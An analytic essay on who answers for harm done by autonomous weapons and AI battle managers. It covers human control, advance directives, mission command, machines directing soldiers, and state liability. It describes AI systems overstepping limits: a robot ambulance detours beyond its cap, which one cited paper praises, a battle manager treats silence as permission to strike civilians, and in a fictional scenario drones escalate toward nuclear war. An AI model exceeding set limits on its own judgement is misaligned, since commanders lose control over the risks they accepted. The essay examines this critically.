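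On this account, people need to be in the "policy loop", where they write the rules a weapon follows, but not in the "firing loop", where the weapon applies them. Some limits are physical. A weapon with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away, and one that carries a single grenade cannot bring down a tall building. Other limits concern place, time and targets. Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that recognises tanks by radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Its commander can keep it away from farms and building sites, or send it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. The commander can also switch off the vibration sensor over soft ground, where tanks barely shake the earth, or add a camera and require every sensor to agree before the weapon fires.

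Suppose a commander orders an autonomous weapon to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square. It destroys each of them because the commander wanted that. Wood calls such a machine will-extending. If it hits a bulldozer by mistake, it was still under meaningful control, provided the commander knew the weapon well enough to foresee that it might.

A commander who has control in this sense can still be at fault. A person who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun but not where the bullets land, and Wood calls such a shot grossly negligent and criminal. The argument therefore identifies who must answer but does not settle whether they did anything wrong.

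A will-offloading system weakens human agency instead of extending it. Wood's standard example is the decision-support system, which gives its recommendation before the human has thought about the problem and so influences what they think next. Many people also come to trust the software's judgement above their own. An officer who simply defers to it no longer makes moral choices, even while pressing the button every time. Wood accepts that good design and training can prevent this. Still, the argument challenges the common assumption that a system with a human in the loop is safe and one with the human off the loop is dangerous.

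The battle manager at the bridge is hard to classify. The commander of the anti-tank weapon decided what to destroy and left the weapon to find it, whereas the commander at the bridge decided only how much danger each soldier could face and let the system choose whether soldiers or civilians would face any. The system made no recommendation, so nobody deferred to one. But Wood expects the person deploying a weapon to judge in advance who may come to harm and for what purpose, and here the system did much of that judging. Commanders can offload their will before a battle as well as during one, and they offload more of it when they hand over a broader task.

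### Directives signed in advance

Setting limits properly takes longer than a battle allows. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that commanders set them beforehand and record them in an advance control directive. Devitt models this on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments, such as tube feeding or resuscitation, they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves.

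A commander would prepare the military version with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and experienced officers. Simulations would slow down a cyber defence that reacts in an instant, and speed up an undersea patrol on which little happens for long periods, so that people could follow events. The finished directive would describe the system and the conditions it suits, the missions it may carry out, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would also separate the functions the manufacturer is responsible for from the behaviour the commander authorises, and specify what the system must record for later review. More senior commanders would have to understand the main points and accept ultimate responsibility for deployment.

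Devitt holds that commanders who sign a directive are responsible only if they decide freely, know the circumstances and can act on their intentions. Misleading information can undermine the validity of a medical directive, and Devitt applies the same standard to war, so a commander who received only part of the facts would not be morally responsible for the plan. This is fairer than the blank check, which ignores what the officer knew. It also means that the commander who signed is sometimes the wrong person to hold responsible, and that an inquiry has to ask who kept the facts from them.

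Advance care directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but Devitt admits that a good deal of evidence suggests they don't improve the outcomes that matter. Clinical conditions change quickly near death, and few conversations about care go deep enough to cover what eventually happens. Battles are no more predictable, but Devitt answers that people can restrict a machine to the functions they have managed to plan for, and that the problem of patients changing their minds about what they agreed to doesn't arise with a machine.

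Unlike a patient, who signs only for their own body, a commander signs for soldiers and civilians who may never see the document. The commander's consent therefore cannot justify the danger to those people the way a patient's refusal justifies withholding treatment. The document does record who decided, on what evidence and with what advice, which is much of what an inquiry needs.

### Handlers

Commanders also need to know how a system behaves in practice. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) suggests that soldiers should relate to opaque AI systems as handlers relate to combat dogs. Nobody can see into a dog's mind, and even a well-trained dog may disobey. Its handler answers for its mistakes because it is the handler's job to decide when to take off the muzzle. Wood thinks Sparrow's earlier comparison of autonomous weapons to child soldiers assumes far more unpredictability than an army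 should accept in a weapon.

Handlers would start working with the system while engineers are still training it. They would learn what data it uses and try to trick or break it, since people who have seen it fail are better at predicting when it will fail again. In the field, they would decide whether using it is lawful and call off a strike that looks too dangerous. Afterwards, they would help technicians find out what went wrong and have a say in any retraining.

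Some evidence suggests that familiarity changes attitudes. *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Michael, 2020) cites a survey of American troops who direct air strikes from the ground. The troops considered drones riskier and less trustworthy than crewed aircraft, but those with more experience of drones were more likely to prefer them. However, the survey measured trust, and experienced people can trust a machine too much.

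Wood acknowledges that the comparison fails in places. Unlike a frightened dog's mistake, which happens in one place, a fault in networked software can spread to many weapons at once. Software also fails for reasons that don't affect dogs, such as poisoned training data. And soldiers can grow too fond of machines. One bomb-disposal soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

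Two practical problems seem more serious. Familiarity takes months to develop, and a maker who retrains the model every few weeks may keep undoing it. The proposal could also shift responsibility to junior people. Wood expects officers to give handlers their tasks, and handlers to judge whether releasing the system is permissible. At the bridge, a sergeant might then have to answer for a 5% cap that a colonel chose.

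### From control to command

Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing meaningful human control with meaningful human command, in which people remain responsible by setting a system's purpose and limits without supervising each action. They argue that the older idea assumes a simple machine and a human who micromanages it. A system that needs constant supervision gives the enemy a communications link to attack and loses the speed the army bought it for. They add that armies already assign responsibility through command. Their model is mission command, a practice dating back to the Prussian army in which commanders give subordinates a purpose and leave the method to them.

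The story of the robot ambulance illustrates this view. The commander picks one of three routes, which has partial cover, and ranks concealment above speed. When the vehicle raises more dust than expected, it slows down, adding 2–3% to the journey, and reports this. These actions are within its orders, but the later 7% detour is not.

The paper treats the detour as a success because the vehicle relaxed a constraint to serve the commander's larger purpose. A good corporal might well have done the same, but would have had to justify the decision. The vehicle cannot do that, and the commander had not yet made the decision when the vehicle acted. If a system may exceed a limit whenever it judges that the mission requires it, no one can tell from the limit what risk the commander accepted. The commander's later approval does not solve this problem, because it was given while the patient was stable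 and might not have been given if the patient had died. A simple remedy would be for the commander to accept the risk before the vehicle leaves, by setting a second limit for use when the link fails, such as a detour of up to 10%.

Hepworth and colleagues also want to make the whole unit accountable through shared controls and norms. This is hard to reconcile with the Australian manual, which gives authority only to individuals.

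### Whether a machine can accept a risk

Hepworth and colleagues base their case partly on an earlier paper. *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* (Bunker, 2020) assesses whether each principle of mission command could apply to machines. Hepworth and colleagues reproduce its ratings and revise several upwards. In the table, "partly" stands for a rating of "yes and no".

| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
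|---|---|---|
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within set bounds |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, as a working model of the mission |

Mutual trust gets a "no" because a commander can have confidence in a machine, but the machine does not trust the commander back. The Association of the United States Army (AUSA), which published Bunker's paper, quotes its statement that machines have no morals or emotions, "nor do they understand honor, integrity or self-sacrifice."

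The "yes" for risk acceptance is much harder to defend, because Hepworth and colleagues base it on the machine's ability to quantify risks. An actuary can calculate the chance that a house will flood without insuring it, while the insurer accepts the risk by agreeing to pay if it floods. In the story of the robot ambulance, Hepworth and colleagues note that the vehicle presented routes with a risk profile for each, which enabled the commander to make an informed choice, so the machine estimated the risk and a human accepted it.

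The two ratings also conflict. In the Australian doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues use, risk acceptance depends on commanders and subordinates developing mutual trust. If a machine cannot take part in that trust, it can hardly meet the full standard for accepting risk. Michael recommends mission command for autonomous weapons because it centres on people and trust and keeps the commander as the ultimate decision-maker. That reasoning supports leaving risk acceptance with the commander.

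A machine may be able to accept risk in a more limited sense, by acting on an acceptance that a person has already made. It goes ahead when the danger is below the person's limit and stops when the danger is above it. This ability is useful, but it makes the machine's decisions depend on the limit that the person set.

### Limits that depend on the machine's own estimates

Many of Wood's limits do not rely on the machine's judgement. A weapon without enough fuel to reach a city will not reach it, whatever its software calculates. The 5% cap at the bridge is weaker, because it restricts a quantity that only the system measures. If the system underestimates a danger, it can exceed the cap while reporting that it has complied.

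Searching through many options makes this worse. Suppose a system compares ten routes, each with a true risk of 20%, and has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly rating any given route below the 5% cap. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one route appears to satisfy the cap is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If one does, the system will choose a route it has misjudged, because no other route passes. The US Air Force experiments of 2025 produced about 300 options per problem, and with that many, a system would almost certainly find one that wrongly appears to satisfy the cap.

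A cap on the risk of each decision can also fail when every estimate is right. A soldier who makes ten moves, each with a 4% risk of death, has about a 34% chance of dying (1 − 0.96¹⁰). If a commander orders a 5% limit without specifying whether it applies to each move or to the whole battle, the machine's programmers have to decide.

Defenders of the view have partial remedies. Wood would require several sensors to agree, or confidence to reach a set minimum, before the system acts. Devitt suggests giving commanders a range instead of a single figure, and training them to read it. The commander would have learned far more from an estimate of "between 1% and 25%" than from "4%". But Devitt also explains that software may report 95% confidence that it sees an enemy truck when the enemy has put out cardboard wheels to fool it, because the figure measures how well the data fit the model, not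 whether a truck is there. The safest orders would therefore combine a cap on estimated risk with limits that hold even when the estimate is wrong, such as a line on the map that soldiers may not cross while the link is down.

### Systems that change after testing

This view assumes that the system used in battle is the same one that people tested. Wood states this assumption and excludes systems that keep learning in the field. The exclusion is sensible, but it rules out the electronic-warfare systems that worry Australian critics. Those systems are useful because they adapt to new signals, and an army that gives them up may lose to one that keeps them.

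Freezing the software during a mission solves part of the problem. A commander could sign a directive for one version only, and the directive would lapse when the maker changed the model. Devitt expects armies to build a library of test results and directives and update it as new data arrive, which would make repeated approval easier. But even a frozen system can encounter conditions that its tests didn't cover. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough to satisfy law and ethics.

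### Whether command responsibility carries over to machines

Some of the view's appeal comes from command responsibility, the legal doctrine that makes commanders liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. Extending the doctrine to machines changes the moral position, though it looks reasonable in theory because commanders would supervise machines much as they supervise troops. When a soldier murders a prisoner, the soldier is guilty of murder and a negligent commander is guilty of failing to stop it. If a machine kills the prisoner, there is no murderer, so nobody answers for the killing if the commander answers only for failing to stop it. If the commander answers for the killing too, they take more blame than people would usually give them had a soldier done it.

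Wood can avoid this dilemma by denying that the machine is a subordinate. If it only executes processes, its commander is more like a soldier throwing a grenade than an officer whose platoon commits murder. This answer works well for the anti-tank weapon. Hepworth and colleagues can't give it as easily, because they describe robots as subordinates and would give them the equivalent of a rank, although they say they don't mean to treat robots as human.

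The practical problems with this view are more worrying than the theoretical ones. A commander can talk to soldiers, notice that one is close to breaking, and punish misconduct before it spreads. Commanders have fewer such chances with software, and people are poor at supervising it. Devitt expects people's attention to fade when a system does very little. When it moves too fast to follow, they feel powerless and may avoid stepping in for fear of blame. It would be unfair to punish someone for failing at a task that hardly anyone could do.

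The best reason to set limits in advance is that commanders can make decisions at a calmer time, before the battle. Some of the weakness remains, because a hurried officer can sign a directive as thoughtlessly as they can approve a strike. Commanders can still answer for machines, but armies should first give them proper training, honest test results and a real power to refuse the system.

### A limit kept on paper and broken in fact

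At the bridge, the system estimated a 4% risk, which was under the cap, but the soldiers actually faced a 20% risk. The commander clearly has to explain why they sent the system to a place where jamming was likely with a cap that relied on the system's own estimates. It is less clear whether the commander accepted the risk that killed the two soldiers.

Whether the commander answers for the deaths depends on what they knew about the system's mistakes. Suppose tests had shown that when the system reports a 4% risk, the true risk is 4% in nineteen cases out of twenty and 20% in the remaining one. The average risk is then 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 20%, or 4.8%, which is within the commander's limit. A commander who knew this accepted the occasional bad estimate, and answers for the deaths as a gunner answers for a stray shell. If the system is wrong one time in ten, the average rises to 5.6%, and relying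 on its estimates breaks the limit. Devitt's conditions would excuse a commander who was given false figures and place responsibility on whoever supplied them.

In version B the cap did not mention civilians, and the system treated that omission as permission to strike. A directive like Devitt's would have had to list the system's permitted missions, so the commander would have had to authorise strikes or leave them out. Wood's account also counts against the commander, because anyone who deploys such a system must think about bystanders beforehand. On this view too, the commander has more to answer for over the strike than over the crossing.

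The commander could have left less to the machine by ordering that, if the link failed, the soldiers hold their positions and the system launch no strikes near civilians. Soldiers might still have died, but a person would have chosen to expose them to that danger. However, such an order may not suit the actual battle. Devitt recalls that at Goose Green, in the Falklands War, a detailed plan nearly led British forces to disaster. A commander might reasonably expect fewer deaths if the system is free to adapt, but would then have to justify trusting its estimates that much.

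## Whether a machine may lead people

Most of the systems discussed so far take orders from people. Wood's anti-tank weapon hunts the vehicles its commander wants destroyed, and the robot ambulance in the story by Hepworth and colleagues sets out on a route its commander picked. The battle manager at the bridge also gives orders to people. It sent four soldiers across open ground, and two died.

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, coined the term "centaur warfighting" for teams in which humans direct machines, after the mythical creature with a human upper body and a horse's legs. Sparrow and Henschke argue in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023) that teams in which machines direct humans will often be more likely. They call these minotaur teams, after the monster with a bull's head and a man's body.

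### Better heads than bodies

The argument starts from the gap between AI and robotics. Early AI researchers expected chess and mathematics to be difficult to automate because people find them difficult. Seeing, walking and handling objects turned out to be harder, although children and animals can do all of them. If software can plan as an officer does but no robot can dig as a private does, an army that wants to automate will replace the officer first.

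Sparrow and Henschke think the success of drones has hidden how hard physical work is for robots, because the air has few obstacles and a drone has little to pick up. On land, a robot has to cope with mud, snow, forests and city streets. People still have to haul ammunition, build defences and clear buildings, and on ships they load weapons and service engines. But software can already combine satellite, drone and helmet-camera feeds to find and rank targets. A gun crew that loads and fires at whatever targets a computer allocates is therefore a minotaur team, meaning a team of people directed by a machine. Sparrow and Henschke cite reports that Ukraine's army had moved in this direction by 2022.

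They were more cautious about a machine doing a general's job. AI does well at wargames because it can play them repeatedly, but simulations represent real terrain and real units poorly. The Chinese landing exercise, in which software managed the flow of command, was itself a simulation, so it doesn't resolve that doubt.

Civilian work offers precedents for machines directing people. In Amazon's warehouses, software decides which goods to ship and tells workers through handheld devices what to collect. It also chooses storage locations to save time, so workers could not find the goods without it. In long-haul trucking, software assigns loads and routes, and sensors report each driver's speed and performance, sometimes with automatic penalties. These cases are good evidence that people will work under a machine's direction, but weaker evidence about battle, because a warehouse worker can resign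 and a wrong instruction usually only sends the worker to the wrong shelf.

Planning software has become much more capable since 2023, as the US Air Force experiments of 2025 suggest, which strengthens one half of Sparrow and Henschke's premise. Progress in ground robots has weakened the other half. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) describes these robots as an important feature of the war in Ukraine and a source of tactical advantage, so armies may need fewer human soldiers on land than Sparrow and Henschke expected.

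That does less to weaken their prediction about who directs whom. If a person steers a robot to a place that software chose, a machine is still directing a human, though the human is now in a shelter instead of in the open. Sparrow and Henschke also warn that the software robots need for rough ground could make AI better at command. Robots would mainly change who is in danger. With enough of them, the army at the bridge could have sent machines across instead of soldiers, and lost equipment when the estimate proved wrong.

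### How advice becomes an order

Sparrow and Henschke expect machines to start leading soldiers by advising them, since few armies would openly rank a program above a sergeant. In 2022 the US Army asked industry for AI to add to a headset that shows soldiers tactical data, and its list included target detection and a "digital battlefield assistant". Sparrow and Henschke doubt that such a system would remain an assistant.

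People tend to trust software too much once it has proved reliable, a habit known as automation bias. The system may also have better information than the soldier, because it draws on many sensors. Once it performs well enough, soldiers who insist on their own judgement endanger themselves and their comrades. Sparrow and Henschke argue that the system's advice eventually acquires the psychological force of an order, and perhaps the institutional force too.

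Much of this would happen even if nobody were biased. Suppose a system is wrong about which of two routes is safer 5% of the time, a soldier is wrong 20% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. Only the soldier is wrong in 0.95 × 0.20, or 19%, of cases, and only the system is wrong in 0.05 × 0.80, or 4%, so the system is right in about 83% of disagreements. A soldier who always defers to the system will be wrong in about one disagreement in six, and one who never defers will be wrong in about five in six, so an army that tracks its casualties will prefer the soldier who defers.

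The calculation leaves out how confident the soldier and the system each are. A soldier who can see a machine gun that the system has missed has a much better chance than one in six of being right. If an army trains soldiers to give way to the system in general, they may give way in this case too.

Sparrow and Henschke suspect that some supposed centaurs are already minotaurs. Scharre's example of a centaur is a US gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and shells, with a human who must approve each engagement. If that human hardly ever contradicts the machine, the machine is in charge and the team is a minotaur. Sparrow and Henschke give no count of how often operators refuse.

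Training may slow the process. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public. Defense One (2026) reports that the cadets were less than half as likely as the public to trust a mistaken chatbot. But survey respondents have time to think and are not under fire, so the difference may not hold in combat.

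### Reasons to obey, and reasons to object

The moral case for minotaur teams is mostly about saving lives. Faster and better-informed direction should help stop friendly units from firing on each other. Commanders also owe it to their troops to avoid needless danger, and a system that finds and ranks targets quickly gives the enemy less time to shoot. Sparrow and Henschke add that if minotaurs usually beat centaurs, an army with a just cause has strong reasons to use them. This argument is the weakest, because both sides in a war generally believe their cause is just. If both adopt minotaur teams, neither gains an advantage, and both have machines directing their soldiers.

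A machine may not care about the people it commands, and might sacrifice them to clear the way for a more powerful robot. Sparrow and Henschke treat this fear as a doubt about whether the software works, which evidence of victories and lower risk to soldiers should eventually settle. Victories alone would not settle it, because armies can win while wasting lives. Casualty figures would help more, but only for the kinds of battle they covered.

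Other objections would apply even if the software worked perfectly. Immanuel Kant held that people must always treat one another as ends and never solely as means, and it is hard to see how a machine could treat soldiers that way. Sparrow and Henschke reply that soldiers agree to serve larger purposes when they enlist, and that human commanders also use them for such purposes. The reply doesn't cover conscripts, who never agreed to serve, and it is doubtful for volunteers who expected human officers. Still, a person decides what the machine may risk lives for. A commander who sets a cap on risk for good reasons, and can explain them to the unit, has shown the soldiers some respect before the machine gives any order.

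Another objection comes from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy which holds that people are unfree if they live under someone's unchecked power, even when that person treats them kindly. A machine's power looks arbitrary in this sense because machines cannot take part in giving and answering reasons. Sparrow and Henschke respond that soldiers are arguably subject to the arbitrary power of their superiors already. They concede too much, because although an officer has great power over soldiers, a more senior officer can overrule that officer and a court martial can examine the officer's conduct afterwards. Software under a working chain of command can face similar checks. The objection is therefore strongest against a system whose decisions nobody reviews, such as the battle manager once the jamming starts.

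Sparrow and Henschke find it hard to dismiss the sense that something would still be wrong. Humans are valuable in a way that machines are not, and putting people under machines seems to express the opposite. But airline pilots already follow a machine's orders in emergencies. If a collision-avoidance system tells them to climb, international rules require them to do so even if a human controller has told them to descend. It would be odd to call this an insult, since the system exists to keep the pilots alive. A battle manager is different because it may sacrifice the people it directs for some other goal. If there is a real insult, it probably lies in that difference, and an army could avoid most of it by letting software direct soldiers but not decide what is worth risking their lives for.

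Parents whose child has died on a machine's order may want to know whom to blame. Sparrow and Henschke expect the law to hold a human further up the chain of command responsible, even if morality does not settle the question. In 2007 Sparrow thought it unfair to blame the commander for an autonomous weapon's choices. In the later article, he and Henschke predict what the law will do but do not argue that the result would be fair, so his earlier objection remains unanswered.

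The two authors conclude that the military case for minotaurs is "remarkably strong", and that a full moral verdict would have to settle the conflict between Kantian respect and the value of good results. They also argue that if machines may not tell people what to do, it is hard to see how machines could be allowed to kill people. Defenders of autonomous weapons could answer that an army has duties to its own soldiers that it doesn't have to its enemies, but they would have to explain why those duties include giving soldiers a human superior.

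### Commanders nobody appointed

Sparrow and Henschke describe something armies may choose because it works. In *The AI Commander Problem*, James Johnson (2023) named a related worry, that machines will in effect become commanders without anyone appointing them. In a shorter essay for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, he argues that AI is never a passive tool, and that an army automating its decision-making turns the software into a strategic actor, intentionally or not.

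The essay illustrates this with an invented war over Taiwan in 2027. Chinese drones receive a warning that a US carrier group poses an imminent threat. Their batteries are low and they are out of contact with headquarters, so they must decide on their own whether to attack. Their attack disables the carrier's defences. The Pentagon then strikes a Chinese naval base, and China hits US bases in Japan and Guam before detonating a nuclear weapon high above the sea off Hawaii. Each government thinks it is acting with restraint, but neither understands the other's signals.

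The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence of how likely such a war is, but it does show that a machine can make a commander's decision without directing any soldiers. The drones coordinate only with other machines, yet they put a ship's crew and eventually two countries at risk. The story also shows that a machine doesn't need a commander's rank to end up in this position, because someone only has to send it out of contact with the means to attack and no clear rule for what to do there.

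Johnson proposes thorough testing, human approval of critical decisions, and strict rules for when a system may decide. Human approval would have failed in his own story because the drones had no link through which to request it. A rule requiring them to withdraw when they lost contact would have prevented the attack if the software had followed it.

Command can also pass from people to a machine when nothing in the chain of command has failed. *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships* (Jadad, 2026) describes organisations that drift from centaur, where people direct the machine, to minotaur, where the machine directs people. This happens as the system improves and people challenge it less, while titles, committees and signatures stay the same. In one example, hospital software sets the default order in which patients receive care, and clinicians keep a limited power to override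 it. Jadad suggests asking who frames the problem, who can redirect the work and who can answer for the result. These terms and questions can help people notice the shift, but the paper has no data on how often it happens.

Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur* calls the same tendency "minotaur drift". It recommends avoiding it at the strategic level and allowing it at lower levels only by deliberate decision. This seems the best practical answer to Johnson. An army cannot guarantee that a link will hold, but it can decide beforehand whether a system may keep directing people after the link fails. If it allows that, an inquiry can find out who decided and why.

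### Whether a machine's order binds a soldier

A soldier must obey a machine's instruction only if someone with authority over that soldier backs it. American military law, for example, makes it a crime to disobey a superior commissioned officer, and no program has been commissioned as an officer.

An officer can back a system's instructions case by case, by reading each one and passing it on, or in advance, by ordering the unit to follow the system's assignments. A soldier who refuses an assignment under an advance order disobeys the officer. But the order applies only within its terms and the officer's own authority, and it cannot make an unlawful act lawful.

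If a soldier obeys a machine and commits a war crime, the relevant rule on superior orders is Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. Acting on an order from a government or a military or civilian superior is normally no defence. The article makes an exception only if three conditions all hold: the soldier had a legal duty to obey, the soldier did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful.

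The treaty does not define "superior", and countries adopted it in 1998, long before this question was pressing. Other articles suggest that a superior must be human. Article 28, on the liability of commanders, refers to a military commander or a person effectively acting as one, and the court can try only natural persons. But Article 33 does not exclude a machine, so the point is open. The condition about a legal duty to obey probably matters more in practice, because a program's instruction creates no such duty without a human order behind it, and the defence then fails whatever "superior" means.

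A soldier under an advance order to follow the system has a much better plea, because a human superior gave that order and the law required obedience. But the court would have to decide which order to examine. The general order to follow the system's assignments looks lawful, though a particular instruction that came through the system, such as to fire on a certain house, may be unlawful. If the court examined only the general order, soldiers could use it to excuse obvious crimes. It would therefore make more sense to examine the particular instruction as well, but Article 33 has no rule for an order whose content a machine fills in later.

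Some soldiers would not need this defence. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes guilt if it means the accused lacked the state of mind that the crime requires. If a headset wrongly marks a farmer as a gunman, and a soldier believes it and shoots, that belief may be a defence, whether the mark was an order or only advice.

### What cadets and the public accept

Law can require soldiers to follow a system, but it cannot make them trust it. Researchers often assume that young officers will trust such systems. Lushenko and Sparrow examined that assumption in a survey of American officer cadets, *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024). Paul Lushenko, of the US Army War College, summarised the result in a podcast with Sparrow and Henschke, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*. He said that cadets can be trained to trust and support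 minotaur warfare about as much as they now trust AI that helps with strategic decisions, but he gave no figure for either level of trust.

The result removes one practical obstacle to minotaur teams, but it could also be a warning, because if training can produce trust, trust is poor evidence that a system deserves it. In the podcast, Henschke also distinguished between trusting a system and the system deserving that trust, and wanted armies to encourage a questioning attitude towards AI. Lushenko added that senior officers have learned to support capabilities they do not trust.

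For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The survey described a war in which US forces used a new AI technology, and randomly varied nine of the technology's features to measure how each affected trust. According to Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, nearly 100 officers responded, giving more than 800 observations. They trusted AI more when it was used for non-lethal purposes, was precise, kept a degree of human control and came under international oversight. An unreviewed battle manager has neither human control nor international oversight. However, Lushenko defined trust as a willingness to use a technology because it seems likely to perform reliably. An officer could trust a system in that sense and still object to taking orders from it.

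In January 2026, Ipsos surveyed 9,000 members of the public online for Jungherr and colleagues, with 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six uses of military AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". Three uses were lethal and three were not, and each group ranged from decision support to full autonomy.

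In every country, people rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones. They gave their lowest rating to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention, but the average for that use fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in support.

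The researchers then estimated how strongly each attitude was associated with support, holding the others constant. A person who scored one point higher on belief in AI's benefits rated military AI 0.45 points higher on average. For hawkish views on military force, the figure was 0.17. The figures below are standardised so that the associations can be compared across attitudes.

| Attitude | Link with support for all six uses | Link with support for the fully autonomous lethal use |
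|---|---|---|
| AI benefits society | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| AI is risky for society | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Machines should never make life-and-death decisions | −0.02 | −0.17 |

Moral opposition to lethal machines was clearly linked to views on their use, but barely linked to views on military AI in general. The researchers were surprised to find a positive link between perceived risk and support for military AI. This suggests that some people fear AI because it is powerful, and want their own side to have it for the same reason.

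None of the survey's six questions was about a machine that sends its own side's soldiers into danger. The closest was about AI that recommends safe evacuation routes, which leaves the decision to people and is meant to protect them. The survey is therefore little evidence of whether the public would accept the order at the bridge. Henschke expects that civilians would distrust an invading army if they knew AI was making its strategic decisions, even if it obeyed every law. Sparrow imagines a soldier at a checkpoint who explains, "A computer told me to be here." Both predictions are plausible, but the survey did not test them.

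### The four soldiers

Sparrow and Henschke say that whether such a team is a centaur or a minotaur depends on where one draws its boundary. At the bridge, the four soldiers and the machine that told them where to go were always a minotaur. The larger team included a human commander who could overrule the machine, so it was a centaur until jamming cut the link and left only the minotaur.

The legal question for the soldiers in the crossing is whether they could have refused. The defence of superior orders does not arise, because they committed no crime by walking into danger. If the commander had told them to follow the system's assignments, refusing would normally have been disobedience. They might argue that the order covered only moves with a risk of up to 5%, and that this one carried 20%. But the system reported 4%, and nobody on the ground could check its figures. It is also unclear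 whether the order, if it did not mention a loss of contact, still applied after the jamming began.

The argument that the crossing would save lives held on the system's figures, but not on the true ones if soldiers and civilians count equally. The system was wrong even though its designers may have made it as careful with the soldiers' lives as they could. Someone who objects to machine command on Kantian grounds would find the order unacceptable even with a correct estimate of 4%.

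The commander could explain the cap to the parents of the dead, but could not tell them why the system sent these four soldiers at that moment. A lieutenant on the spot could have told them, though perhaps not well. Sparrow said in the podcast that computers will not be able to explain to a grieving relative why their son has come home in a body bag.

The commander could have ordered that, if the link failed, authority would pass to the most senior soldier present and the system's assignments would become advice. That soldier would usually be right to follow it, but could look at the open ground before sending anyone across. But the army would then be asking a corporal, perhaps with seconds to decide, to overrule a system that is usually right and to answer for the result.

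## The view that states, institutions and makers should answer

On one view, the army that bought the battle manager, the company that built it and the government that sent it to war should answer for the two deaths, and it is a mistake to look for one guilty individual. A corporal with seconds to overrule a machine is a poor choice to answer for them, and the commander who set the cap may have relied on false test results. The families need compensation and an explanation, and an institution can provide both even if everyone in it was careful.

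### Why the state owns what its army does

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the general rules on state responsibility in 2001. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct that counts as its own breaks one of its international obligations. Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ counts as the state's own, whatever the organ's function and however junior the official. The armed forces are a state organ, so if a private on duty shells a market, the shelling counts as an act of the state. A state that commits a wrongful act must repair the damage as far as it can, pay for the rest and, if that is not enough, acknowledge the breach or apologise.

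Legal scholars disagree about whether these rules cover an attack that no human can stop. Boutin argues in *State Responsibility in Relation to Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* that the link between any human act and the harm may be too weak for the rules to apply. Gaeta writes in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (2024) that Boutin would solve this with Article 8, which covers people outside the state who act under its direction or control.

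Gaeta replies that the rules never required a causal link. A state is an abstraction that can act only through people, so the law stipulates whose conduct counts as the state's. Once soldiers launch an attack, it is the state's attack, including anything the weapon does that they didn't intend. Gaeta also finds Boutin inconsistent. Boutin accepts that a state is responsible when an operator can barely influence a weapon, because commanders chose to use it. Gaeta argues that the same reason applies to weapons that nobody can stop, since commanders choose to use those too.

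A practical reason to prefer Article 4 is that it avoids the strict test of control that the International Court of Justice applied in the Nicaragua case of 1986 to rebels whom the United States had supported. The court did not attribute the rebels' conduct to the United States, even though it had financed and equipped them and selected their targets. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, warn that using this test for an army's own weapons would make states harder to hold responsible. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) proposes treating weapons that can change their own rules as agents of the state, similar to its organs. This reaches the right result but seems unnecessary, since the soldiers who launch the weapon already belong to a state organ.

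If Gaeta is right, Sparrow's puzzle about the machine's choice doesn't arise for states.

### When an honest mistake breaks no rule

Attributing an attack to a state doesn't establish that the attack was unlawful. Mauri (2024), in *"Killer Pays"*, points out that many duties in the law of armed conflict require only reasonable care, such as doing everything feasible to check a target, so a reasonable mistake does not breach them. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and the Pentagon called it an honest mistake.

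Mauri argues that existing law works well when a state breaks the rules deliberately or carelessly, for example by sending a weapon suited to the open sea into a crowded city. The hard case is what Mauri calls a false positive, in which a well-tested, properly used weapon hits legally protected people for reasons nobody could have foreseen. This closely resembles the modified bridge case, in which a well-tested system exceeds its limit on civilian harm. No individual deserves blame in such cases, and the state may not have broken the law either.

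Courts could stretch existing law to cover such cases. In *Kotilainen and Others v. Finland* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights held Finland responsible because police had not confiscated a gun before a school shooting, although they had no sign of an immediate threat to life. But Mauri notes that the United States, Israel, China and Russia do not accept the authority of such courts. He also worries that stretching the law could weaken it.

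### War torts

A tort is a civil wrong for which a victim can claim compensation. One act, such as an assault, can be both a tort and a crime. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) applies the idea to armed conflict. A war tort is a serious violation of the law of armed conflict for which a state is responsible, whether or not anyone also committed a war crime. For autonomous weapons, Crootof proposes strict liability, under which the state pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. The state could defend itself by showing that the victim knowingly took an unreasonable risk.

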